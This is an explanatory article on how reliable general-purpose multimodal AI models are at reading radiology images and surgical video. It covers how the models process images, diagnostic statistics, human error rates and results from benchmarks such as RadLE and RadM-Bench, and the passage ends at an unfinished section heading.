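# Can General-Purpose Multimodal Models Be Trusted as Aids in Surgery and Radiology?

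## What are general-purpose multimodal models, and how might surgeons and radiologists use them?

A general-purpose multimodal model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that accepts pictures or video as well as text. Its maker offers it for broad use rather than for any medical purpose. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People use them to write letters, fix computer code and plan holidays, but they can also upload a chest X-ray or a clip from a gallbladder operation, ask what it shows, and usually get an answer.

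Radiology is the medical specialty that interprets X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound. Radiologists and surgeons both spend much of their day working out what images show, so a tool that takes an image and returns an opinion is appealing. Whether a clinician should trust that opinion depends on how the model produces it and what the clinician plans to do with it.

### From pixels to a sentence

A vision-language model (VLM) is any model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Its core is a language model, which works on short pieces of text called tokens and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A digital image is a grid of brightness values, so the VLM first has to convert the grid into lists of numbers of the same form.

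Software first shrinks the image to a standard size and cuts it into small squares called patches. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into squares of 14 pixels a side, gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A neural network called the visual encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers and mixes in information from the other patches, so that the numbers for a patch at the edge of the lung also reflect the rib beside it. A smaller network then converts these lists into image tokens, which the language model can process. The language model receives the image tokens and the words of the question as one long sequence and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Openly published models such as LLaVA work this way. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the full designs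 of their commercial models, which may differ in the details.

That last step does not ensure that the answer is based on the image. The wording of the question and the patterns the model absorbed from its training data also shift the probabilities. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explained this in a briefing paper for its outside advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). It wrote that the output of such a model reflects "probabilistic predictions about the derived relationships" in its training data, some of which may be irrelevant to the question.

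Some detail may also be lost before the image reaches the encoder. A digital chest X-ray measuring 2,688 pixels a side, shrunk to 336, keeps one pixel for every 64, and a hairline fracture can be only a few pixels wide. Many newer models accept larger images, which reduces this loss. Shades of grey can also be lost. A CT scanner records tissue density on a scale of several thousand values, and a radiologist moves a viewing "window" along that scale to bring out lung, bone or brain. An ordinary picture file holds 256 shades at one fixed window, so a slice exported at the lung setting loses most of the detail that would show a lesion in the spine.

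Leaving out most of the examination causes the larger loss. A CT scan of the chest and abdomen contains several hundred slices, and researchers have often reduced such scans to one or two images. Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on MRI scans of brain tumours. They used the dataset's outline of each tumour to calculate its centre, took one slice through that point in each of three directions, and combined the slices into one image. Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, asked two radiologists to choose one decisive image from each of 180 studies, because most of the seven models they tested between December 2024 and March 2025 accepted only one image or a few.

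Both methods were sensible for an experiment, but in each case somebody had already found the abnormality. Much of a radiologist's skill lies in finding a small lesion on slice 212 without being told to look there, and a correct answer about a hand-picked slice is no evidence that the model would have found it. A single slice also doesn't show whether a structure continues above and below it. A round white spot in the lung may be a nodule or a blood vessel running through the slice, and radiologists scroll up and down to tell which.

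Video has the same problem. A two-hour operation filmed at 25 frames a second contains 180,000 frames. Sampling one frame a second leaves 7,200, and 20 evenly spaced frames are about six minutes apart, which is long enough for a clip to slip off an artery. Even a well-chosen frame leaves out motion, such as how tissue gives when the surgeon pulls on it or which direction the blood is coming from.

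### Three kinds of system

Claude is a general-purpose model. Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI to decode their medical results* describes how Judith Miller, a 77-year-old in Wisconsin, asked Claude to explain the results of an imaging study and felt better prepared for her follow-up appointment. An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that Claude "is not designed or marketed for making clinical diagnoses".

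Microsoft's LLaVA-Med, one of the seven models that von der Stück and colleagues tested, is a medical VLM. Its developers took LLaVA, a general model, and trained it further on biomedical images and their captions. Like LLaVA, it accepts free-form questions about an image.

A task-specific model does one job. Aidoc, for instance, sells software that checks CT scans of the head for suspected bleeding and alerts the radiologist, who cannot type in a question about another part of the scan, such as the sinuses. Developers of such systems generally need large sets of labelled images for that one task (*The Effect of Structured Context on Chest Radiograph Interpretation*, 2026). According to the FDA, these older, non-generative models are generally reproducible, whereas a generative product may give different outputs for the same input.

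Evidence about software built to detect brain bleeds, such as Aidoc's, does not apply to general-purpose chatbots. A hospital cannot conclude from a successful trial of Aidoc's software that a chatbot can detect bleeds, or from a chatbot's poor score on head scans that a product built for them would also do poorly.

Companies also build products on general-purpose models, which makes it harder to separate those models from medical products. The FDA notes that broad "foundation" models are typically not made for an individual product or intended as medical devices, but that other firms adapt them. One foundation model could underlie both a program that identifies tumour tissue on a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the biopsy report. Each needs its own evidence, and the law often treats them differently because regulators go largely by the medical purpose a maker claims.

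### Where a model might fit into the work

A radiologist who opens a study first checks that it is the right patient and the right examination, and that the images are good enough to read. The radiologist reads the request form to learn why another doctor ordered the scan, and compares the images with earlier scans, if there are any, to see what is new. The radiologist then works through the images region by region, takes any measurements needed, and decides which findings matter. The report describes these findings and ends with a short conclusion, the "impression", which may be the only part a busy colleague reads. If something is urgent, the radiologist telephones the doctor who ordered the scan before signing the report.

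A surgeon's decisions are spread more widely than a radiologist's. Before an operation, the surgeon decides whether to operate, which procedure to use, and how to reach the diseased part without damaging the tissue around it. During the operation, the surgeon must quickly identify each structure, judge whether it is safe to cut, and decide whether to stop or call for help. Afterwards, the surgeon records what happened and watches for complications, some of which require another operation.

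The lowest-risk use of a model along this path is checking the text of a finished report, without any images, for contradictions such as a tumour on the left in the findings and on the right in the impression. *What are the top uses for ChatGPT in radiology?*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, lists wrong-side and wrong-scan-type errors among those that such checks might prevent. A false alarm takes up a few seconds of the radiologist's time. A wrong correction could cause harm only if the radiologist accepted it, and the harm would usually take hours or days to reach the patient, during which the treating doctor might catch the error.

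Drafting the report is a much bigger step, since the model now drafts the findings and the radiologist corrects and signs them. In an emergency department, a colleague may act on the signed report within minutes, and until then only the radiologist can catch a mistake. A missed fracture is harder to catch than an invented one because the draft contains no sentence about it for the radiologist to question.

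In a second reading, the radiologist forms an opinion before consulting the model. The radiologist can look again and dismiss a false finding, but it can also lead to another scan or a biopsy over the following days or weeks. If both the radiologist and the model miss the same cancer, it may go unnoticed until the patient has symptoms.

In triage, the model reorders the queue of scans so that suspected emergencies come first. This is riskier than it sounds, because if the model puts a brain bleed at the bottom, the patient may deteriorate within minutes or hours, before any radiologist has opened the scan. The best hope then is that a doctor at the bedside sees the patient getting worse and calls radiology.

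Surgical planning allows more time. A model might summarise the scans, list the possible approaches or estimate the risks, and the surgeon, radiologist and anaesthetist usually have days to object. If they miss an error, though, the surgical team may discover it only during the operation, when they find that the anatomy differs from the plan.

During an operation, there are only seconds to catch a model's error. In gallbladder removal, the surgeon must cut the cystic duct and spare the common bile duct, which lies close by and can look much like it. A model that mistakes one duct for the other, or fails to warn the surgeon, could contribute to a serious injury. Only the surgeon and the assistants can notice the error, and they are busy operating. A correct label can also fail if it takes ten seconds to appear, because the tissue has moved by then.

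A model could draft the operative note from dictation or video. An error in the note might cause no harm for years, until another surgeon relies on it before reoperating. Only the people in the room know what happened, so if the surgeon signs a wrong note, later readers have little to check it against.

Surgeons seem to favour the slower uses. *Artificial intelligence in general surgery* reports a survey of 364 general surgeons in Turkey in May and June 2025. Of these, 36% used AI of some kind in clinical practice, and respondents saw the greatest benefits in preoperative planning, documentation and risk prediction.

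### How many people already do this

Nobody has a good count of how many people show medical images to general-purpose chatbots. The 2026 surveys included closely related questions, but none about this.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) has the fullest figures on doctors' use of AI. It covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Its summary gives current professional use as over 80%, but in the detailed results, 72% had at least one use of AI in their practice and a further 9% were unsure which uses their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI for "assistive diagnosis", up from 12% in 2024. These figures cover all types of AI, so they include both task-specific hospital software and ChatGPT.

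Two weaker sources mention general chatbots. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, from a market research company, puts ChatGPT at 83% and Gemini at 50% among the AI tools that physicians use. The ChatGPT figure may include versions made for clinicians, and the main uses listed, such as reviewing guidelines and comparing drugs, do not involve reading images. Black Book Research's *4 in 5 RSNA Radiologists Say Their Organizations Quietly Use "Shadow AI" Outside Formal Governance*, a December 2025 press release, covers tools that radiologists' employers have not approved, including generic language models. About 63% of respondents said these tools appeared most often in drafting reports or impressions. A press release is weak evidence for a percentage, but this one suggests that some of this use happens without hospital oversight.

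Patients are easier to survey. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 US adults, 51% said they use AI chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports from the same survey that 34% use them for at least one health reason, with 25% using them to work out what is causing symptoms and 20% to understand lab results. Pew did not ask about images. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in a February and March 2026 poll that 13% of the US public had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to an AI tool. That figure may include images, but KFF did not count them separately. *ChatGPT becomes a new waypoint in the patient journey* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that some patients upload their scans, but gives no number.

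Patient use matters because it can take the clinician out of the process. Patients now see about 44% of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan does, according to research cited in Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026). If a patient asks a chatbot about the report and the answer is wrong, nobody else is there to notice. Doctors are uneasy about this, and in the American Medical Association's survey, 46% would never or rarely want patients to use AI to interpret radiology reports and images. Patients also have reservations about clinicians using AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, 81% said a provider should tell them that AI is analysing their scans.

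### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

To judge how well a model does any of these jobs, researchers need to measure missed disease and false alarms separately. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A single accuracy figure can hide poor performance on either. For example, if 5% of head scans show a bleed, a program that always answers "no bleed" is right 95% of the time but misses every bleed.

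Suppose that 1,000 head scans include 50 with a bleed, and that a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It flags 45 of the 50 bleeds and misses 5. Of the other 950 scans, it clears 855 and wrongly flags 95. Only 45 of the 140 flagged scans have a bleed, so the positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged patient has the disease, is 32%. The negative predictive value, the chance that a cleared patient is free of it, is 99.4% (855 of 860).

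Predictive values depend on how common the condition is among the patients tested. If 300 of the 1,000 scans showed a bleed, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 270 true flags and 70 false ones, and a flag would be right 79% of the time. Test results from a curated set of images can therefore be misleading. Florea and colleagues balanced their mammography questions so that each possible answer came up equally often. That is a fair way to compare models, but fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer in breast screening, so a flag there would be far less likely to be right.

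The sensitivity of general-purpose models is harder to measure because they answer in sentences. Florea and colleagues made the model finish by choosing a single letter. Von der Stück and colleagues let the models answer freely and, where a model listed several diagnoses, counted the first as its answer. A radiologist at work has neither a forced choice nor a rule for which diagnosis to count. Researchers could count "Possible small bleed, correlate clinically" as flagging a bleed or as noncommittal, and the model's measured sensitivity depends on which they choose.

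## How reliable would a model have to be?

How reliable a model has to be in radiology or surgery depends on what the clinician does with its answer, how much harm each kind of error causes, whether anyone is likely to catch the error in time, and what the patient would get without the model. A program that detects 90% of brain bleeds might be useful to a radiologist who has already read the scan and wants a second opinion. If a hospital let the same program decide which scans a radiologist opens, no radiologist would see the scans of one in ten patients with a brain bleed. In a clinic a day's drive from the nearest radiologist, the program might give the best reading available.

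### How probable should a finding be before anyone acts on it?

Suppose a model reports a bleed, and the probability that the bleed is real is p. If the doctor acts and there is no bleed, the patient suffers the harm of a false alarm, F. If the doctor does nothing and the bleed is real, the patient suffers the harm of a miss, M. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × F and doing nothing costs p × M. Acting is the better choice when

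(1 − p) × F < p × M

Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), so the doctor should act when

p > F / (F + M)

Pauker and Kassirer brought this kind of reasoning to doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two thresholds because an unsure doctor can also order another test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and test further in between.

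In the earlier example of 1,000 head scans, with a bleed in 5% of them and a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, only 32% of the model's alarms were true. Whether that is enough depends on what acting on an alarm involves. If it means that a radiologist opens the scan at once, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. Suppose a missed bleed is 50 times as bad. Acting is then justified when the chance of a bleed is above 1/51, or about 2%, and 32% is well above that. If acting means opening the skull, a false alarm is a disaster too. Suppose it is half as bad as a miss. The threshold then rises to 33%, and 32% is slightly too low.

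The same threshold applies to the scans that the model clears. Of the 860 patients it clears in the example, 5 (about 0.6%) have a bleed. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a wasted look, 0.6% is below the threshold and the radiologist could skip those scans. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.5%, so the radiologist has to read all of them and the model saves no reading. Choosing between 50 and 200 is a judgement about how bad the two outcomes are, which no experiment can settle. A hospital that relies on a model has made that judgement, even if only implicitly.

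A larger share of alarms are also true where disease is common. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* tested a task-specific fracture detector with a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 94.0%, and 94.3% of its alarms were true. But just over half of the cases had a fracture. If only 5% had one, about 44% of the detector's alarms would be true. Specificity helps most at low prevalence. Raising the head-scan model's sensitivity from 90% to 99% would increase the share of true alarms only from 32% to 34%, whereas raising its specificity to 99% would increase it to 83%.

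### How often do radiologists and surgeons get it wrong?

People often propose human performance as the bar, which requires knowing how well humans perform. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) gives a day-to-day error rate of 3–5% and a rate of about 30% in retrospective studies. These figures are less contradictory than they look because they can have different denominators. If 10 of 100 X-rays are abnormal and the radiologist misses three, the error rate is 3% of all the X-rays and 30% of the abnormal ones. Mixing the two kinds of rate can make a model look better than it is. The head-scan model misses 10% of bleeds, and although those misses are only 0.5% of all scans, this doesn't make it far better than a radiologist with a 3–5% error rate.

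Brady prefers the term "discrepancies" because two competent radiologists can reasonably disagree, and there is often no biopsy or autopsy to settle who is right. He describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own earlier ones in 32%.

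Discrepancy rates vary with the scans and with who checks them. *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams* (Crone, VanZant and colleagues, 2025) compared community radiologists' readings of 301 scans of injured patients with later readings by specialist emergency radiologists. The readings differed in 24.9% of the scans, and in 8.6% the difference changed the patient's care. Seven patients needed surgery or another invasive procedure because of the second reading. The patients were badly hurt and on their way to a major trauma centre, so the rate is probably higher than in ordinary work. Crone and colleagues also cite pooled CT discrepancy rates of 7.7% overall and 2.4% for major discrepancies. The pooled major rate was 2.0% when the second reader could see the first report and 12.1% when they could not, which suggests that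 many published rates are too low.

At night, the alternative to a model may be a trainee. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* covers 993 CT and MRI examinations that trainees reported on call. Consultants disagreed with 14.5% of the reports, and 5.6% contained a discrepancy that changed the patient's management. In some hospitals, an emergency physician reads the X-ray before any radiologist does. *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department* found discrepancies in 6.5% of 16,111 X-rays interpreted by emergency physicians. Only about 20 of the discrepancies were major. This doesn't show that emergency physicians are better than radiologists, because most of the images were plain X-rays of chests and limbs, which are simpler than trauma CTs.

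In gallbladder removal, serious injuries are much rarer than major discrepancies in CT reports. Surgeons most fear cutting or blocking a bile duct, which can raise mortality as much as threefold. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Burns, Connor and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies and found 18,259 such injuries in 6,513,599 operations, or about one in 360 (0.28%). Rates in the larger studies ranged from 0.09%, in a British study that counted only injuries needing reconstruction, to 2.57% in an American one. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports major injuries in 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergency ones.

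An accuracy of 99% would be excellent in most of radiology but may be poor in the operating room. A model that mislabelled the bile duct in 1% of operations would be wrong more than three times as often as surgeons injure it. Most of those errors might do no harm because the surgeon would ignore them, but a model that surgeons can safely ignore would also do little to prevent injuries.

### Should a model have to do better than people?

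Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* that when their department in Copenhagen started using a task-specific program to assess arthritis in knee X-rays, the program misclassified the first patient. Surprised by how sceptical this made them, the team asked their colleagues what error rates they would accept. The 44 people in the analysis would accept 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI. The limit for AI was lower than the error rates earlier studies of the task had measured, which were 10–14% for human readers and 13% for this program.

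Two of the women interviewed in Sweden for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* gave a good reason to hold AI to a stricter standard than radiologists: a machine's errors are systematic. A radiologist who tends to overlook tumours behind the heart works in one hospital, and the next patient there may get a colleague with different habits. If a thousand hospitals install a model with that weakness, patients in all of them are exposed to it at once. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) raise another problem in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*: nobody has established who is responsible for an AI system's error when no clinician has reviewed the image. Prejudice may also play a part in the stricter standard, as Lenskjold and colleagues suspect that people forgive a co-worker more readily than a machine.

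Both points apply most strongly when one model replaces many human readers, and much less when it advises them. Yet clinicians are, if anything, stricter about advice. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% wanted AI to outperform the average specialist in screening, and 80.1% wanted that in decision support, presumably because specialists see little point in consulting a less accurate model. But a less accurate model can still help if it makes different mistakes. If a radiologist misses 5 bleeds in 100 and a model misses 10 different ones, the model could flag all 5 that the radiologist missed.

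A stricter bar also reduces the work a program saves radiologists. According to Nash and colleagues, makers of task-specific programs can push sensitivity for abnormal chest X-rays above 99%, but specificity then falls to between 28% and 67%. At 28%, the program sends 72 of every 100 normal X-rays back to the radiologist, which eliminates most of the saving. In Britain, the reason for using the program is to save radiologists work, since Nash and colleagues report a 30% shortage of radiologists and an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report.

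### What if nobody else would read the scan?

The most thoroughly worked-out case for accepting lower reliability comes from tuberculosis. Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues (2025), in *WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings*, explain the World Health Organization's (WHO) latest targets for new tests. A test that analyses sputum on a laboratory instrument must detect at least 90% of cases, while one that a village clinic can run on urine or a swab without an instrument needs to detect only 65%. WHO's advisers based these figures on a model of how many patients each kind of test would reach in India, Kenya and South Africa.

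Suppose 100 people in a district have tuberculosis. If 60 of them can get to the laboratory, a test there that detects 90% of cases finds 54. If 90 can get to the village clinic, a test that detects 65% finds 58 or 59. The less sensitive test finds more cases once it reaches about 38% more patients than the other.

WHO still requires a specificity above 98% for all these tests, because doctors will start treatment on the result. For triage, *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* cites a WHO minimum of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. A triage test can raise far more false alarms because a positive result leads only to another test, which will catch most of them. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025), which also cover software that reads chest X-rays, now include a test with only moderate sensitivity for places that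 existing tools cannot reach.

WHO could accept 65% sensitivity for tuberculosis because it had modelled what a test with that sensitivity would achieve. A clinic can't do the same for a chatbot whose sensitivity nobody has measured on patients like its own, so the tuberculosis case doesn't show that any reading from a general-purpose model is better than none. A wrong "all clear" can be worse than no answer if a patient who would have travelled to the city stays at home. The argument for accepting a less sensitive test also fails if the cheap reading replaces a better service instead of reaching people who had none.

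### What does "no worse than a radiologist" mean?

Nash and colleagues propose that an autonomous program should prove non-inferior to the standards for human reporting. Non-inferiority means the new reader is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin, which the researchers should fix before they see the results.

Suppose radiologists find 90% of bleeds and a hospital will tolerate a model that finds up to 3 percentage points fewer. In a large trial, the model finds 89%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.5 points worse to 0.5 points better. The worst plausible result is within the 3-point limit, so the model passes. In a small trial, the model also finds 89%, but the interval runs from 6 points worse to 4 points better, so it fails. Researchers often describe the second kind of result as "no significant difference". This doesn't mean the model is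 just as good as the radiologists, though readers take it that way, because a small enough trial will fail to find a difference between almost any two interpreters of scans.

The margin sets how many extra errors are acceptable. In a hospital that sees 1,000 bleeds a year, a margin of 3 percentage points could mean 30 more missed bleeds. For rare, serious complications, even a margin that sounds strict may be far too loose. With a bile duct injury rate of 0.28%, a margin of half a percentage point would allow the rate to almost triple.

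The choice of radiologists to compare the model with matters just as much. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that radiologists' sensitivity in reading chest X-rays ranges from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the disease. A maker could truthfully advertise a model as non-inferior to radiologists after comparing it with those at the bottom of that range.

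### How many cases without an error are enough?

A model that has made no serious error in 100 operations could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as about 3%. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned surgeons against inferring safety from a clean record, using a rule he took from the statistician Hanley. If the true error rate is r, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For more than about 30 cases, that rate is close to 3/n, which is why the rule is called the "rule of three".

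A model that makes no errors in 100 operations could therefore still have an error rate of 3%, about ten times the rate of bile duct injury. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error, or about 4,700 if one error occurs. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been up to 0.4% or up to 12%.

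An error rate can be measured only on cases where the error could have happened. If 5% of 3,000 head scans show bleeding, there are 150 bleeds to find. Finding all 150 establishes only that a model misses fewer than 2% of bleeds. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 bleeds, or about 60,000 scans at the same rate. A few hundred test images can therefore reveal that a model is bad, but they are too few to establish that a good one is safe.

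The cases must also be independent. Three thousand frames from ten gallbladder operations are much closer to ten cases than to 3,000, since each patient has only one set of ducts.

### When do 36 wrong frames matter?

Suppose a model labels the anatomy in a surgical video once a second and gets 99% of the frames right. In an hour, it labels 3,600 frames and gets 36 wrong. Whether this matters depends almost entirely on how the errors are distributed.

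If the errors are independent, they are scattered and last a second each. Software can remove most of them by showing a label only when at least two of three successive frames agree on it. The chance that two or more of three frames are wrong is about 0.03%, which leaves roughly one bad label an hour. But errors in video are rarely independent. Smoke, blood or inflamed tissue can hide the ducts for half a minute at a time, and unusual anatomy lasts for the whole operation. With the same 99% accuracy, all 36 errors may then come in one unbroken stretch, during which the model labels the common bile duct as the cystic duct while the surgeon is deciding where to clip. A vote among neighbouring frames can't correct this because they are all wrong, and the label would look steady throughout.

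Adding more models may not help either. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 openly available language models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions without images. The models averaged 73.5% correct without reference material. If three such models erred independently, all three would be wrong on fewer than 2% of questions. But when Wind and colleagues combined models in threes, all three chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions.

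The models also tended to make dangerous errors on the same questions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong answers could cause real harm. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose one of these answers. Choosing a set-up for its higher average accuracy could also mean accepting more of these errors. When the models received passages from an online radiology reference, they scored 76.0% and made high-risk errors on 9.6% of questions. A more elaborate search raised the score to 78.1% and the high-risk errors to 10.3%. These differences are small, and the test involved no images.

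A much larger example from surgery involves robotic instruments controlled by a surgeon, with no AI model. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) compared robotic and ordinary keyhole gallbladder removal in 737,908 older Americans. Among patients at similar risk, the two methods had almost the same combined rate of complications, reoperations and readmissions. But bile duct injuries that needed surgical repair were three times as common with the robot, at 0.72% against 0.23%, and the ratio was the same for low-risk and high-risk patients. The records can't prove that the robot was the cause, since many surgeons were still learning to use it. Whatever the cause, the worst complication was so rare that a threefold difference had almost no effect on the combined rate.

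An average can also hide poor accuracy in one group of patients. The emergency physicians' X-ray readings agreed with the final reading in 94.1% of adults, but in only 70.8% of children under seven. Those children accounted for only 240 of the 16,111 readings, so a model with the same weakness could misread nearly a third of their X-rays and lower its overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

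## How accurately do general-purpose models read medical images?

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five general-purpose models on 50 deliberately hard cases. Two radiologists chose the cases from submissions by radiologists and trainees at several institutions. Each case was one image (24 from CT, 13 from MRI and 13 X-rays) with a single correct diagnosis that an expert could reach from the image alone. In August 2025, the team uploaded the images to the models' ordinary websites with reasoning modes switched on and asked only for the most specific diagnosis. An exact diagnosis earned one point, and a partly correct diagnosis earned half a point. Each model answered every case three times. Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees also answered the cases.

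The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29%, OpenAI's older o3 23%, xAI's Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. More reasoning time barely helped GPT-5. When the team ran it through OpenAI's API, it scored 25% on the lowest reasoning setting, at about 10 seconds a case, and 26% on the highest, at 66 seconds.

Three months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave the same 50 cases to Google's new model. It scored 51% on the website and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. In a case of acute appendicitis, GPT-5 had considered Crohn's disease and two kinds of telescoped bowel, then chosen one of the telescoped bowel diagnoses. Gemini 3 Pro located the appendix, described its swollen wall and diagnosed appendicitis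 correctly.

That is fast progress, but the evidence for the claim in the title is weak. With only 50 cases, the 51% score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points. The trainees' score is also uncertain. The original paper reports 45% overall, but its scores by type of scan (57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays) average 56%. If 56% is right, Gemini 3 Pro only roughly matched the trainees.

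Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the RadLE scores are most useful as a record of progress. The team planned a larger second version, RadLE 2.0, with more detailed scoring of the models' reasoning.

### How do the models go wrong?

Datta and colleagues also read the reasoning that the models wrote before answering and sorted the mistakes into errors of perception, interpretation and communication. Their examples come from GPT-5.

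One image showed a ureterocele, in which the lower end of the tube from the kidney balloons into the bladder. GPT-5 missed the ballooning, described clusters of cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. Missing a finding, reporting one that isn't there, and putting one in the wrong place are all errors of perception. In another case, GPT-5 detected a cyst in the middle of the chest but did not place it inside the right atrium of the heart, where it was.

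In an error of interpretation, the model describes the image correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. GPT-5 correctly identified that a collarbone was too high, a sign of a dislocation of the joint at the top of the shoulder, but it diagnosed a dislocation of the shoulder joint itself. It could also settle on a diagnosis too early. In a patient with Joubert syndrome, an inherited malformation, it identified an abnormality in the brainstem but diagnosed a different brainstem disease, and its output included the phrase "no further explanations needed".

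In one communication error, GPT-5 reported that a chest X-ray showed a slender heart and flattened diaphragms, which are signs of overinflated lungs, but then concluded that the X-ray was normal.

The taxonomy also lists four biases familiar from human psychology. For example, GPT-5 tended to diagnose unusual malformations of the lung's blood vessels as pneumonia or a clot, perhaps because its training data contained so many cases of those. In another example, GPT-5 identified two abnormal fusions between bones of a patient's foot but named only one in its answer. This error may be due to the test instructions, which asked for a single diagnosis.

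A radiologist can spot a conclusion that contradicts the findings just by reading the text, but omissions are as hard to catch here as in a draft report. Datta and colleagues illustrate the errors but don't count them, so a hospital can't use the taxonomy to predict which will be most common. They also describe the biases as observed tendencies, because a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer.

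### Are the test cases like ordinary work?

RadLE is harder than ordinary radiology work. The two radiologists looked for cases that separate experts from novices, and neither the people nor the models got the patient history that a radiologist normally has. A model that scores 30% on such "spot diagnoses" would probably do better on a typical day's scans. However, RadLE is easier than ordinary work in one way, because every image showed a disease and models were therefore not penalized for reporting disease in healthy patients.

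Exam scores usually overstate models' ability. Datta and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on exam-format questions from a radiology society's "Case of the Day", about the same as expert radiologists. Exam questions are often multiple-choice. With four options, random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right on average, and a model that can rule out two wrong options gets half. The wording may also give away the diagnosis, and published questions may be in the model's training data.

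Testing models on single key images also overstates their accuracy, because they don't have to find the relevant image themselves. A team led from Henan Provincial People's Hospital in China measured this effect in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), using a 720-case test called RadM-Bench. Half the cases are English-language teaching cases from Eurorad, a public library, and half are routine cases from a Chinese teaching hospital. The team tested ten models, including GPT-4o, o3 and two versions of Gemini Flash, but no radiologists.

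Each model had to list five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two radiologists, who didn't know which model had written which answer, gave each diagnosis up to three points. For a patient with an inherited swelling disorder affecting the small bowel, "angioedema" earned one point, "hereditary angioedema" two, and the full diagnosis with its cause and location three. Points counted in full for the first diagnosis, 80% for the second, and so on down to 20% for the fifth, so a complete diagnosis in second place earned 2.4. The model's score was the highest of its five results.

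No model averaged even 1.5. All ten did better with the patient's history and a few key images than with the history alone, so the images helped. For the routine cases, the team then replaced the key images with the whole scan, converted to video. All eight models that could take every frame did worse, by 5% to 31%. A radiologist would expect the whole scan to improve results, since it contains everything in the key images and more. Even then, the models had help from a radiologist, who had set the viewing window to suit the disease.

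The commercial models did better on the teaching cases than on the routine ones. With images, o3 averaged 1.14 on the teaching cases and 0.79 on the routine cases. The second score is lower than it would have earned by naming the right broad class of disease first every time. All ten models did worse when the routine histories were translated from Chinese into English, so the language probably doesn't explain the gap. Prior exposure may explain part of it, since some of the Eurorad cases had been online for decades. But several Chinese open models did better on the routine cases, so the kind of data a model has trained on probably matters as well.

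The RadM-Bench results also suggest that rare diseases don't always make a test harder. On the teaching cases, nine of the ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones. On the routine cases, seven of the ten did better on common diseases when given only the history. Teaching cases tend to show a rare disease at its most typical, and a model may have been trained on many published descriptions of it. A test full of rare diseases can therefore be too easy or too hard. RadLE is probably too hard, because its images were not public and a reverse image search found no copies online.

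### What happens when half the X-rays are normal?

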